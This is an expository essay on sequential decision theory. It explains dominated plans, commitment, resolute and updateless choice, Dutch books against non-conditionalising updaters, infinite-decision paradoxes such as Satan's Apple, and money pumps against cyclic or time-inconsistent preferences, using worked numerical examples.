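# Commitment, updateless choice and the avoidance of dominated strategies

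## Plans, dominated plans and the ways an agent can choose

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. The textbook case is a single choice under uncertainty, but many choices come in series, with news arriving in between. A saver, for example, sets a budget in January and reviews it in March. The study of such series is called dynamic or sequential choice. A recurring puzzle is that an agent can make each choice sensibly, by its own standards at the time, and still end up with a worse result than it could have had, even though another course of action, available from the start, would have done better no matter what happened. Decision theorists disagree about whether this shows a fault in the agent and about what the agent should do to avoid such results.

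### Trees, plans and beliefs

A decision tree is a diagram of an agent's choices and chance events in the order they occur. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, uses a small one in which someone draws a ball from an urn of 90 amber, blue and green balls. The agent can take a safe option that pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue, or it can wait for a bet. If it waits, it first learns whether the ball is green. If the ball isn't green, the agent guesses amber or blue and wins 1 if it is correct. Let a green ball pay nothing either way.

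A state is a full description of everything that affects the result and is outside the agent's control. Here there are three states, one for each colour. A plan (many writers say "strategy" or "policy") is a full list of what the agent will do at every point it might reach. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it learns anything in the problem. If the agent knows that the urn holds 40 amber, 20 blue and 30 green balls, its prior is 4/9 for amber, 2/9 for blue and 3/9 for green. A plan's expected utility is its value to the agent in each state, multiplied by that state's probability and summed over all the states.

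| Plan | Amber | Blue | Green | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Hold out, then bet on amber | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/9 |
| Hold out, then bet on blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/9 |

The ex ante best plan is the one with the highest expected utility under the prior. Here, that plan is to hold out and bet on amber.

Now the agent holds out and learns that the ball is not green. The standard rule for revising beliefs is conditionalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states that an agent that becomes certain of a proposition it had given a positive probability should adopt its old probabilities conditional on that proposition. Amber had 4/9 of the remaining 6/9, so its probability is now 2/3, and blue's is 1/3. Betting on amber still looks best, which matches the original plan.

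That agreement is not automatic, and the table doesn't show where it could fail. The agent chooses once, among rows, in the table but twice in the tree, and choosing a row doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what it prescribes at the second point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is rather controversial whether the table and the tree depict the same problem. Much of the dispute over commitment grows out of this question.

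### What makes a plan dominated

A dominated plan does worse than some other available plan in every state. Calling a plan dominated is a serious criticism because the definition doesn't involve probabilities, so an agent can't defend the plan by pointing to its beliefs. Writers often use a slightly weaker definition, on which a dominated plan never does better than its rival and does worse in at least one state. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) sets out a dominance principle of this weaker kind, but requires that the event in which the plan does worse have a positive probability. None of the three plans for the urn dominates another in either sense.

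A plan with a lower expected value than another is not necessarily dominated by it, although people often use the word that way. For example, the plans (0, 0) and (-100, 10,000), written as payoffs in two states, have expected values of 0 and 4,950 if the states are equally likely. Neither dominates the other, because (0, 0) pays 100 more in the first state and (-100, 10,000) pays 10,000 more in the second. The second plan has the higher expected value whenever the probability of the second state is above 1/101, just under one per cent. Anyone who faults an agent for choosing (0, 0) must therefore rely on the prior, and an agent that has since learned which state it is in may answer that the prior is out of date.

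Neither (4, 0) nor (0, 4) dominates (1, 1), but if the agent can toss a fair coin between them, its expected payoff is 2 in each state, which beats 1 in both. (1, 1) is also not optimal under any prior. If the first state has probability *p*, the other two plans have expected payoffs of 4*p* and 4(1 − *p*), and one of those is always at least 2. However, the mixture dominates (1, 1) only on average over the coin toss. If the result of the toss counts as part of the state, there are four states, and in two of them the mixture gives 0 while (1, 1) gives 1. An agent that ends up with (1, 1) has therefore chosen badly by any prior, but no alternative was certain to do better.

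Some writers also call a plan dominated when the agent prefers the lottery that another plan yields, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. This ignores which outcome occurs in which state. If the two states are equally likely, anyone who likes larger numbers will prefer the lottery from (1, 5) to the lottery from (4, 0), because 5 beats 4 and 1 beats 0. But (1, 5) does not dominate (4, 0) state by state, because 4 beats 1 in the first state. Dominance in the lottery sense also depends entirely on the agent's own attitudes. A very cautious agent may prefer a sure 0 to an even chance of -100 or 10,000, and for that agent the gamble is "dominated" despite its higher expected value.

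Exploitation is a separate idea. A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson insists that the agent must know the whole set-up in advance, since losing money to somebody who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent caught in a money pump follows a dominated plan, because it ends up with what it had at the start, minus the payment, when it could have refused the offers.

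The converse fails. In Gustafsson's counterexample, an agent gets an endless series of offers, each of which adds to its money, but if it accepts them all it must hand everything back and pay a little extra. Stopping after any number of offers is worse than stopping after one more, and never stopping is worse than refusing at the outset. Every plan is therefore dominated, so even a perfectly reasonable agent must follow a dominated plan, though it needn't let anybody exploit it. Gustafsson concludes that exploitability, rather than passing up a sure gain, is the mark of irrational preferences. It also seems safe to draw the narrower conclusion that following a dominated plan counts against a way of choosing only when an undominated plan was available, as one always is when the number of plans is finite.

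### Five ways of choosing

Suppose an agent gives full weight to money it receives today and half weight to money it receives on any later day. On Monday it can take 35 in cash, or it can leave the money in an account and withdraw either 60 on Tuesday or 100 on Wednesday. On Monday it can also pay the bank 10 to lock the account until Wednesday.

On Monday, the agent values the cash at 35, Tuesday's withdrawal at 30 and Wednesday's at 50, or 40 after the fee. But on Tuesday, the agent gives full weight to the 60 available that day and still values Wednesday's 100 at only 50.

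An agent that chooses myopically treats each choice as if it were the last. On Monday it sees 35 on one side and no money today on the other, and takes the 35. A naive agent looks further ahead. It picks the plan that looks best now, which is to leave the account open and wait for Wednesday, but it doesn't ask whether it will later depart from that plan. On Tuesday it looks again and withdraws the 60. (The usage is loose: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "naive" and "myopic" as names for one approach, while Gustafsson keeps them apart.)

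Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices by reasoning backwards from the end of the tree, then choosing now based on those predictions. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would withdraw on Tuesday. An open account is therefore worth 30 to it and a locked one 40, so it pays for the lock. This is an example of binding, which means using an outside device to remove or penalise one's own later options. If the bank sold no lock, the agent would take the 35.

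These three agents are all recomputing agents, which means that at each step they use their present beliefs and preferences to choose among the options still open. A resolute agent instead adopts a plan and carries it out because it adopted it, even when it would choose something else if it reconsidered. In this example, it resolves on Monday to wait, and on Tuesday it does not take the 60.

| Way of choosing | Monday | Tuesday | Worth on Monday's weights |
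|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | takes 35 | – | 35 |
| Naive | leaves the account open | withdraws 60 | 30 |
| Sophisticated | pays 10 for the lock | cannot withdraw | 40 |
| Resolute | leaves the account open | waits | 50 |
| Updateless | leaves the account open | waits | 50 |

An updateless agent does at each point what the ex ante best plan prescribes there, whether or not it committed to that plan earlier. In the table, updateless choice looks the same as resolute choice, but the two differ if the agent first thinks about the account on Tuesday. A resolute agent has then adopted no plan to stick to, so it withdraws. An updateless agent works out that the best plan at the outset would have been to wait, so it waits. However, updateless choice was meant for agents whose beliefs change while their wants stay the same. Here the wants change, so being updateless also means favouring Monday's weights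 over Tuesday's, which would need a separate argument.

The sophisticated agent ends up with 100 on Wednesday, less the fee. Leaving the account open and waiting would have brought the same 100 without the fee. So although this agent looked ahead most carefully, it followed a plan that is worse, whatever weights are used, than another plan on its own tree.

Ulysses is in the same position. He would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He reaches Ithaca with some humiliation, although one branch of the decision tree leads there with none. Whether he followed a dominated plan depends on whether a plan counts as available if the agent would not carry it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does not. Ulysses should treat his later choice as a fact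 about the world, assigning probability one to staying, and his best remaining option is to be tied to the mast. The encyclopedia grants that he is rational at the moment of choosing while his conduct over the whole voyage is suboptimal. Defenders of resolute choice would say that the better plan was available all along, provided that the agent can keep to it. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether the agent can do so without acting against its own preferences.

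Looking ahead can harm an agent more than paying a fee would. Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* gives a decision tree with three steps. The agent can stop at the first step with outcome *d*, stop at the second with *c*, or go on to the third and choose between *b* and *a*. At the first and last steps it ranks the outcomes *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*, from best to worst. At the middle step it ranks them *a*, *d*, *c*, *b*. An agent that reasons backwards sees that it would take *b* at the last step, so at the middle step it would stop at *c* to prevent that. Since it prefers *d* to *c* at the first step, it stops there with *d*, even though it prefers *a* to *d* at every step. A naive agent, which Lotito calls "myopic", goes on to *b*, and a resolute one, on Lotito's account, reaches *a*.

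Sophisticated and resolute agents are both dynamically consistent, meaning that they never depart from the plan they set out to follow. A sophisticated agent chooses a plan that its later preferences will let it carry out, while a resolute agent follows its plan even if it later prefers something else. Economists often use the term more strictly. Siniscalchi requires the preferences themselves to agree, so that whatever looks best at a later point also looked best at every earlier one. The agent with the bank account is not dynamically consistent in this stricter sense, however it chooses.

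This literature also often refers to causal and evidential decision theory, which are ways to value a single option. An agent that follows causal decision theory ranks its options by what each would bring about, while one that follows evidential decision theory ranks them by how good an outcome it should expect on learning that it had taken each. The two rankings agree in most trees but can differ when somebody has predicted the agent's choice.

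### Where the ideas come from

Strotz and Thomas Schelling separately recognised the value of limiting one's own future choices in the mid-1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a consumer who is free to reconsider a spending plan will obey it, even if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that the consumer generally won't, unless he discounts the future at a constant rate. (With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the saver above would already prefer Tuesday's 60 on Monday, so the preference would not change between the days.) Strotz called the consumer who overlooks this a "spendthrift", and offered the others two strategies, binding precommitment and consistent planning, which means choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Schelling, writing on bargaining in 1956, argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly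 giving up options, because the other side must then adjust. From 1976 on, the economist Peter Hammond used sophisticated choice to argue for expected utility theory. He held that only an agent that obeys the theory can be sure of carrying out whatever plan looks best at the start. Mark Machina in 1989 and Edward McClennen in 1990 replied that agents whose attitudes to risk violate the theory can avoid the losses if they don't treat what remains of a tree as a new problem. McClennen gave resolute choice its fullest defence. Updateless choice came from outside the universities. The *Timeline of decision theory*, a web chronology, dates Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong to 13 August 2009, and notes that the name "updateless decision theory" does not yet appear in it. Dai considered how a decision algorithm should choose an output when it can read its own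 source code and its input is a string of memories and sense data.

By then, several different problems had led to much the same advice, which was to settle on a plan and let it govern later choices. Strotz considered a consumer whose tastes change, Machina and McClennen considered agents with stable tastes but unorthodox attitudes to risk, and Dai wanted a theory less prone to the paradoxes that affected existing ones. The agent with the urn had none of these problems. It conditionalised, maximised expected utility, and lost nothing by working out its choice afresh. This leaves the question of which agents need commitment or a fixed prior to avoid dominated plans.

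## When working the plan out afresh at every step is safe

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. Before leaving the house, the agent sees a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it rains. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The two forecasts are equally likely. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is 0.8, so leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 2. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain is 0.2, so leaving it has an expected value of 8. The agent has four possible plans.

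| Plan | Worth after a rain forecast | Worth after a dry forecast | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it only after a rain forecast | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Always take it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always leave it | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Take it only after a dry forecast | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A recomputing agent doesn't need this table. It waits for the forecast and then compares the values of its two options. After a rain forecast it takes the umbrella, which is worth 6 rather than 2; after a dry forecast it leaves the umbrella behind, which is worth 8 rather than 6. It therefore carries out the plan worth 7 without having adopted it.

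### Why the two calculations agree

Write *P*(*o*) for the prior probability of observing *o*, and *EU*(*a* | *o*) for the expected utility of the act *a* by the probabilities conditional on *o*. A plan π prescribes the act π(*o*) after *o*. Its expected utility by the prior is the sum, over every state *s* and observation *o*, of *P*(*s* and *o*) times the payoff of π(*o*) in *s*. Since *P*(*s* and *o*) equals *P*(*o*) × *P*(*s* | *o*), the terms can be grouped by observation:

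*EU*(π) = Σ *P*(*o*) × *EU*(π(*o*) | *o*), summed over all *o*.

Each act appears in only one term. Changing what the plan prescribes after a rain forecast alters the rain term but not the dry term, so the sum is largest when every term is as large as it can be. The recomputing agent maximises *EU*(*a* | *o*) at the observation it makes. The factor *P*(*o*) scales all its options there equally, so it doesn't affect their order. If two acts tie, either one belongs to some ex ante best plan. If *P*(*o*) is zero, the term adds nothing, so what the agent does there doesn't affect the plan's ex ante value.

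The same argument covers longer trees if one starts at the last choices, replaces each with the value of its best option, and moves back a step. But the agent then has to look ahead. Suppose the forecast costs 0.5. Without it, the agent does best by taking the umbrella, which yields 6; with it, the agent gets 7 minus the fee, or 6.5. A myopic agent refuses to pay because the fee brings nothing by itself, and ends up with 6. A sophisticated agent pays, and so does a naive one. The naive agent doesn't ask whether it will stick to its plan, but this is harmless here because the plan that looks best now will still look best later. Siniscalchi states the general result that if attitudes to risk don't change and the agent updates by conditionalising, its preferences are dynamically consistent even in the strict sense, and reasoning backwards finds the best plan. Maher (1992) points out in *Diachronic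 Rationality* that, under similar conditions, free evidence can never lower the expected utility of later choices.

An agent that carries out an ex ante best plan can't be following a dominated one, because a plan that did better in every state would have a higher expected utility under any prior. With the weaker definition of dominance, the prior must also give some probability to the states in which the dominated plan does worse. The result also rules out bad plans that no other plan dominates. For instance, taking the umbrella only after a dry forecast beats the plan worth 7 whenever the forecast is wrong, so the plan worth 7 doesn't dominate it.

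### What the result takes for granted

The derivation relies on seven conditions.

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fixed preferences | Wants that shift between steps, like those of the saver with the bank account |
| Expected utility | Valuing an act after one observation partly by what another observation would have brought |
| Complete preferences | Pairs of options that the agent neither ranks nor counts as equally good |
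| Conditional updating | Any other planned response to evidence |
| Perfect memory | Forgetting earlier news or choices, or confusing two points in the tree |
| Payoffs that do not depend on what one would do elsewhere in the tree | A predictor who rewards the agent after one forecast for what it would have done after the other |
| Finitely many choices | Endless series of offers, and trees with no best plan |

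Preferences can shift in less obvious ways than the saver's. Suppose an agent counts only today's and tomorrow's payoffs, and must choose between 5 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday. On Monday it plans to take the 5, because Wednesday is beyond its horizon. On Tuesday, Wednesday is within its horizon, so it waits for the 8. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, avoid this problem by having the agent count every payoff in full up to a fixed final date.

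The expected-utility condition allows the agent to ignore branches it can no longer reach. In the urn problem, with payoffs listed in the order amber, blue, green, an agent that prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) should also prefer (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), because the only change is that green now pays 1 under both options. This is an instance of the statistician L. J. Savage's postulate P2, often called the sure-thing principle. Siniscalchi shows that the converse also holds. If an agent's choice between amber and blue, once it knows the ball isn't green, doesn't depend on the green payoff and always agrees with its earlier ranking of plans, then that ranking must obey this pattern. Many people's choices violate the pattern, so they can't count on a fresh calculation to match their plan.

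The usual axioms of expected utility concern preferences at one moment, so they don't guarantee that an agent's preferences agree over time. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adds dynamic consistency as a separate axiom: an agent prefers one continuation to another before it acts if and only if it still does just after acting. Pitis is right not to require the same agreement before and after news arrives. Before the forecast, always taking the umbrella beats always leaving it, by 6 to 5, but after a dry forecast leaving it is better. The recomputing agent changes its ranking of those two plans, but its actions still match the best plan.

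Incomplete preferences break the derivation because there may be no single highest value. Imperfect memory breaks the step that relies on each act appearing in only one term, because an agent that can't tell two points apart makes one choice for both. A predictor breaks the same step. If somebody sets the payoff after a rain forecast by guessing what the agent would do after a dry forecast, the same act appears in two terms. Everitt and colleagues say the usual model, in which the world has no information about the agent except its actions, is accurate for a chess program but often not for agents that are part of the world they act in.

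### Bets against other ways of updating

An agent can update incorrectly without doing any worse. Leaving the umbrella is worth more than 6 whenever the probability of rain is below 0.4. If an agent lowers its probability of rain to 0.35 after a dry forecast, when conditionalisation gives 0.2, it still leaves the umbrella and gets the full 7. If it lowers the probability only to 0.45, it takes the umbrella on both forecasts and gets 6. Whether the mistake lowers the agent's payoff depends on the decision tree. But for any updating rule other than conditionalisation, someone can design a tree in which the agent is certain to lose.

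The philosopher David Lewis proved this in a seminar handout at Princeton in 1972, and Paul Teller published the proof the following year, according to the blog post *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018). A set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one, but which together lose it money in every state, is known as a Dutch book. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives a recipe for building one. Let *E* be a piece of evidence with probability 0.5, and let the probability of a hypothesis *H* given *E* be 0.6. The agent plans to have a credence (a degree of belief) of only 0.5 in *H* if it learns *E*. Today a bettor sells it three tickets, at prices the agent considers fair:

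- a ticket that pays 1 if *E* and *H* are both true, for 0.30;
- a ticket that pays 0.60 if *E* is false, for 0.30;
- a ticket that pays 0.10 if *E* is true, for 0.05.

If *E* turns out to be true, the bettor returns and offers 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if *H* is true. By then the agent thinks 0.50 is a fair price, so it sells.

| | *E* and *H* | *E* but not *H* | Not *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the three tickets | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
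| Payout from the three tickets | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Price received for the ticket on *H* | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Payout owed on the ticket on *H* | −1.00 | 0 | – |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The two tickets at 0.30 amount to buying a bet on *H* for 0.60, with a full refund if *E* is false. When *E* is true, the agent sells that bet back for 0.50 and loses 0.10. The ticket at 0.05 only spreads the loss, so the agent loses 0.05 in every state instead of 0.10 only when *E* is true. In general, the loss is the gap between the two credences in *H* multiplied by the probability of *E*. If the agent planned a credence above 0.6, the bettor would reverse every trade except the sale of the ticket at 0.05.

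The blog post restates the theorem without mentioning bets. If an agent doesn't plan to conditionalise, there is a pair of options today, and another pair for each thing it might learn, such that in every state the options it prefers add up to less than the ones it rejects. The agent therefore follows a dominated plan when a better one was available. An agent that conditionalises is safe from such losses. Skyrms explains that a bettor who trades with it on both days can't win anything he couldn't also win by trading only today, and de Finetti had already shown that nobody can make a Dutch book in a single round against credences that obey the probability axioms.

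Maher, who credits the point to Isaac Levi, argues that an agent with foresight can avoid the loss because it will anticipate the second offer. Buying the tickets leads to a certain loss of 0.05 and refusing them leads to 0, so the agent refuses. Maher compares the later bet to a tax on winnings. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not can reasonably turn down an even bet on rain if he will owe tax when he wins.

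This works only if the bettor makes no further offers. Skyrms notes that the bettor can still come back when *E* is true and offer 0.50 for the ticket on *H*, and the agent knows that it will sell. By its present credences, there is a 0.5 probability that it will give up something worth 0.60 for 0.50, so refusing the tickets today has an expected value of −0.05, the same as buying them. If the bettor improves every trade by 0.01 in the agent's favour, buying the tickets leads to a loss of 0.01 if *E* is true and 0.02 if it isn't, while refusing them has an expected value of −0.045. The agent therefore buys, accepting a certain loss that it can see in advance. The later offer is credible, because a bettor who started with the same prior and conditionalises values the ticket on *H* at 0.60 and gains by buying it for 0.50. Skyrms seems to me to have the stronger argument as far as the theorem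 goes, since the agent can foresee its later choice but can't control it.

 

It is still unclear how much the theorem proves, because a similar argument seems to prove something false. Bas van Fraassen used one to defend a principle called Reflection: on the supposition that your credence in *H* will later be *r*, your credence in *H* now should be *r*. Maher's counterexample is a person who knows that after ten drinks he will feel sure he can drive safely. He obviously shouldn't believe now that he would be right. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) separates the two arguments. The bets against somebody who violates Reflection guarantee a loss only if the bettor can read that person's later credence without error, since otherwise he may fail to make the second offer. The bets against somebody who follows a rule other than conditionalisation guarantee a loss without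 that assumption. Rescorla claims only that the failure of the argument for Reflection doesn't refute the case for conditionalising, not that the case is settled. A later paper, *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022), extends Lewis's theorem to cases in which the proposition the agent updates on may be false.

The theorem also allows for a change of mind. Someone who drops a prior because they decide it was biased hasn't conditionalised, but according to the blog post this isn't irrational. The post criticises only agents that plan from the start to update in some other way. An agent also needn't avoid every experience that would distort its beliefs. In one of Maher's examples, a bettor wins 1 for calling a coin toss correctly and loses 2 for a wrong call, so he would rather not bet if he thinks heads and tails are equally likely. He can first talk to a man who has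 a 90 per cent chance of knowing the result, but who is so persuasive that the bettor will come away certain he is right. The evidence doesn't support certainty, but the conversation still has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70, compared with 0 for staying away. However, Maher proves that when other things are equal, and in particular when the agent could learn the same facts without the distortion, it can always maximise expected utility without departing from conditionalisation. This agrees with the umbrella calculation, and the proof doesn't depend on a cunning bettor.

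### Endless series of choices

With infinitely many choices, an agent can meet all the other conditions, get every choice right and still lose for certain. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man who offers infinitely many bets on which toss of a fair coin will be the first to land tails.

| | Loses | Wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
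| Bet 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails comes on toss 1 | 3/2 |
| Bet 2 | 4 if tails comes on toss 1 | 9 if tails comes on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| Bet 3 | 10 if tails comes on toss 2 | 21 if tails comes on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| Bet 4 | 22 if tails comes on toss 3 | 45 if tails comes on toss 4 | 1/16 |

Every bet has a positive expected value, and these values add up to 2. Yet anybody who takes all the bets loses 1. If tails comes on toss 1, they win 3 and lose 4; if on toss 2, they win 9 and lose 10; and so on. Taking no bets therefore dominates taking them all. The derivation for the umbrella added up expected values term by term, which is always legitimate for a finite sum. For this infinite list, the order of addition matters, because adding up each bet over the states first gives 2, while adding up the bets within each state first gives −1.

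Because the stakes of these bets keep doubling, an upper limit on utility could block them. It wouldn't help with the same paper's best-known case, Satan's Apple, which involves only one apple, cut by Satan into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, adding any given piece gets her more apple without penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has lost the Garden anyway, and the extra piece still gets her more apple. So taking each piece is better than refusing it, whatever she does about the rest, but if she follows this reasoning for every piece, she must leave the Garden.

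If Eve must choose all the pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues reject the reasoning, though it works in finite cases. If green trousers go better than any others with every combination of shoes, shirt and socks, the best outfit includes them, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. But this assumes there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best set of pieces, because she can improve on any finite set by adding one more. She should pick some large finite number and accept that a larger one would have been slightly better.

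Choosing piece by piece is harder. If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to the first million pieces and no more. If she believes that refusing the first piece would cause her to refuse all the others, and that taking it would cause her to take them all, she should refuse it. But suppose she is sure at every step that her present choice has no influence on her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece and lose the Garden. A mere resolution to stop after a million doesn't help, in their view, because when the next piece comes she will still do better by taking it. They compare her to an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37. (An evidential decision theorist might disagree, if the advisers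 think alike, because a refusal by one would then be evidence that the others refuse too. The three authors are causal decision theorists and don't accept this.)

Some disasters of this kind require no such concession. In another of their puzzles, God repeatedly offers a man in Purgatory two later days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. The man accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is that he never considers which later offers he will accept. Gustafsson develops this point into a general defence for the endless series of offers in which an agent that accepts everything must hand back its winnings and pay extra. Suppose the agent were rationally required to accept every offer. At the first offer, an agent with foresight would predict that it will accept all the rest, so that accepting now would lead to a loss and refusing would not. It would therefore refuse, which contradicts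 the supposition. To show that accepting everything isn't even permissible, Gustafsson adds a cautious rule against choosing an option that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to.

The agent need not always take the first exit. In one variant, the agent can leave at the first exit by paying the exploiter a little to go away, or at the second with its original holding intact. Gustafsson tentatively suggests leaving at the second. He argues that any reason for going on to collect some particular sum would be arbitrary, so the agent wouldn't find it compelling when the time came to stop.

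Gustafsson's proof assumes that refusing an offer ends the series, but for Eve it doesn't. If she refuses the first piece, she is still offered the second. She predicts that she will take infinitely many later pieces whatever she does now, and given that prediction she is right to take this one, so no contradiction follows. Foresight therefore protects an agent that can end the series by refusing, but not one that must keep choosing and can't influence its own later choices. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on the same family of puzzles, likewise finds that such agents are open to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious defect.

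Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like Eve are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that the underlying principle, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected. The principle is certainly generous. The agent that planned to move to 0.5 could also have escaped the bettor by binding itself to refuse all his offers, yet few would say that its way of updating was therefore beyond criticism. But that agent could instead have conditionalised. Eve has no such remedy, because her preferences are already steady and she has no evidence to mishandle.

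## Preferences that make a recomputing agent lose for certain

Eve lost the Garden because she had infinitely many choices to make. An agent with only two or three choices can also lose for certain if its preferences run in a circle, change with time or depart from expected utility, even if it updates correctly and remembers everything. If the agent doesn't look ahead, one series of offers is enough to take its money. Looking ahead protects it from that series, but an exploiter can often reorder the offers so that looking ahead makes the agent pay.

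### Preferences that run in a circle

Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose the drinker would pay up to 2 for any of these improvements.

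In the standard money pump, the drinker starts with a cup containing one lump of sugar. An exploiter offers to swap one lump for three, then three for two, and then two for one at a price of 1. Refusing any offer ends the series. A myopic drinker accepts all three offers and ends up with the original cup, having paid 1.

A naive drinker must first pick a plan, but every possible result is worse than some other. Gustafsson's rule for choosing a plan rejects a result only if another available result beats both it and everything it beats. This excludes paying for one lump, since getting one lump for free beats both that and two lumps. The drinker may therefore plan to stop at two lumps. But by the third offer the free one-lump cup is no longer available, and paying 1 for one lump still beats two lumps, so the drinker pays.

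A sophisticated drinker predicts that payment. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping three lumps and ending up with one lump after paying 1, so the drinker would refuse it. This means that accepting the first offer leads to three lumps, which the drinker prefers to one. The drinker accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

In the Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter first offers to go away if the drinker pays him 1. If the drinker refuses, he offers two lumps for the one, and if the drinker refuses again, he offers three lumps for the one. This time, accepting any offer ends the series. At the last offer, the drinker would take three lumps. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to three lumps, and the drinker prefers two to three, so the drinker would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to two lumps, and the drinker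 prefers one lump less 1 to two lumps, so a sophisticated drinker pays at the first offer.

| Way of choosing | Standard pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | one lump less 1 | three lumps |
| Naive | possibly one lump less 1 | two or three lumps |
| Sophisticated | three lumps | one lump less 1 |

Only the sophisticated drinker loses money in the second pump. The myopic drinker sees no reason to pay 1 for a cup already in hand, so turns down two lumps and takes three.

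Critics often object that backward reasoning requires an agent to trust its own future rationality even after it has acted irrationally. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't require such trust, because every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series. Suppose the drinker could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. The drinker would then take three lumps, so refusing two lumps a moment earlier was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument shows that the drinker can't reach the second offer rationally, so paying at the first is the only rational move.

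The drinker could object that refusing every offer was never a real possibility, since a later self would have accepted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the same defence of Ulysses. Gustafsson accepts that the first choice is rational given the preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves because they prevent the agent from carrying out the better plan.

Another objection is that the drinker may dislike "one lump less 1, when I could have had it free" more than "one lump less 1", because they are different results. Gustafsson replies that if agents may distinguish results however they like, no series of choices will count as irrational. He allows a distinction only where it is rational to care about it. For example, someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome and Rome to mountaineering, yet prefer mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down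 mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences needn't form a circle, since staying at home out of cowardice is a different result from staying at home instead of visiting Rome.

### Tastes that change with time

Suppose an agent values a payment at its amount divided by (1 + the number of days until it arrives). It holds a claim that pays 100 on day 10 and can swap it for one that pays 150 on day 11.

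| Viewed from | 100 on day 10 | 150 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/11 = 9.09 | 150/12 = 12.50 |
| Day 9 | 100/2 = 50 | 150/3 = 50 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 150/2 = 75 |

On day 0, a dealer offers the swap for a fee of 1. The later claim is worth 11.50 after the fee, so both a myopic agent and a naive agent that plans to wait until day 11 accept. On day 10, the dealer offers to swap back for another 1. The agent now prefers 99 immediately to a later claim it values at 75, so it accepts. It ends up with 98, although it could have kept the 100 by ignoring the dealer.

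A sophisticated agent predicts that it would make the second swap. On day 0, it values swapping twice at 99/11 − 1 = 8 and not swapping at 9.09, so it declines the first offer. It keeps its 100 but misses the 150, which it would have preferred on day 0 even after the fee.

The dealer can still make this agent pay. Suppose the agent already holds the claim to 150 and knows that on day 10 the dealer will offer 100 in exchange, with no fee. On day 0 the dealer offers to cancel that future offer for 1. If the agent declines, it expects to end up with the 100, which is worth 9.09 to it now. If it pays, it expects to keep the claim, which is worth 11.50 to it now after the fee. So it pays, and receives 150 less the fee, when it could have had the full 150 by refusing both offers. The saver who bought a lock from the bank was in the same position.

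Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove exactly which weights on future payments avoid such reversals. If an agent can use a new list of weights at every step, its plans stay the same in every environment if and only if each later list is a constant multiple of the original list over the remaining dates. This is because the choice between two dated payments depends only on the ratio of their weights. In the example, day 10 has 12/11, or about 1.09, times the weight of day 11 when viewed from day 0, but twice the weight when viewed from day 10. The dealer offered 1.5 times as much money for the later date, which is between these two ratios, so the agent preferred the later payment on day 0 and the earlier one on day 10. Whenever such a ratio changes, some pair of payments can produce a reversal.

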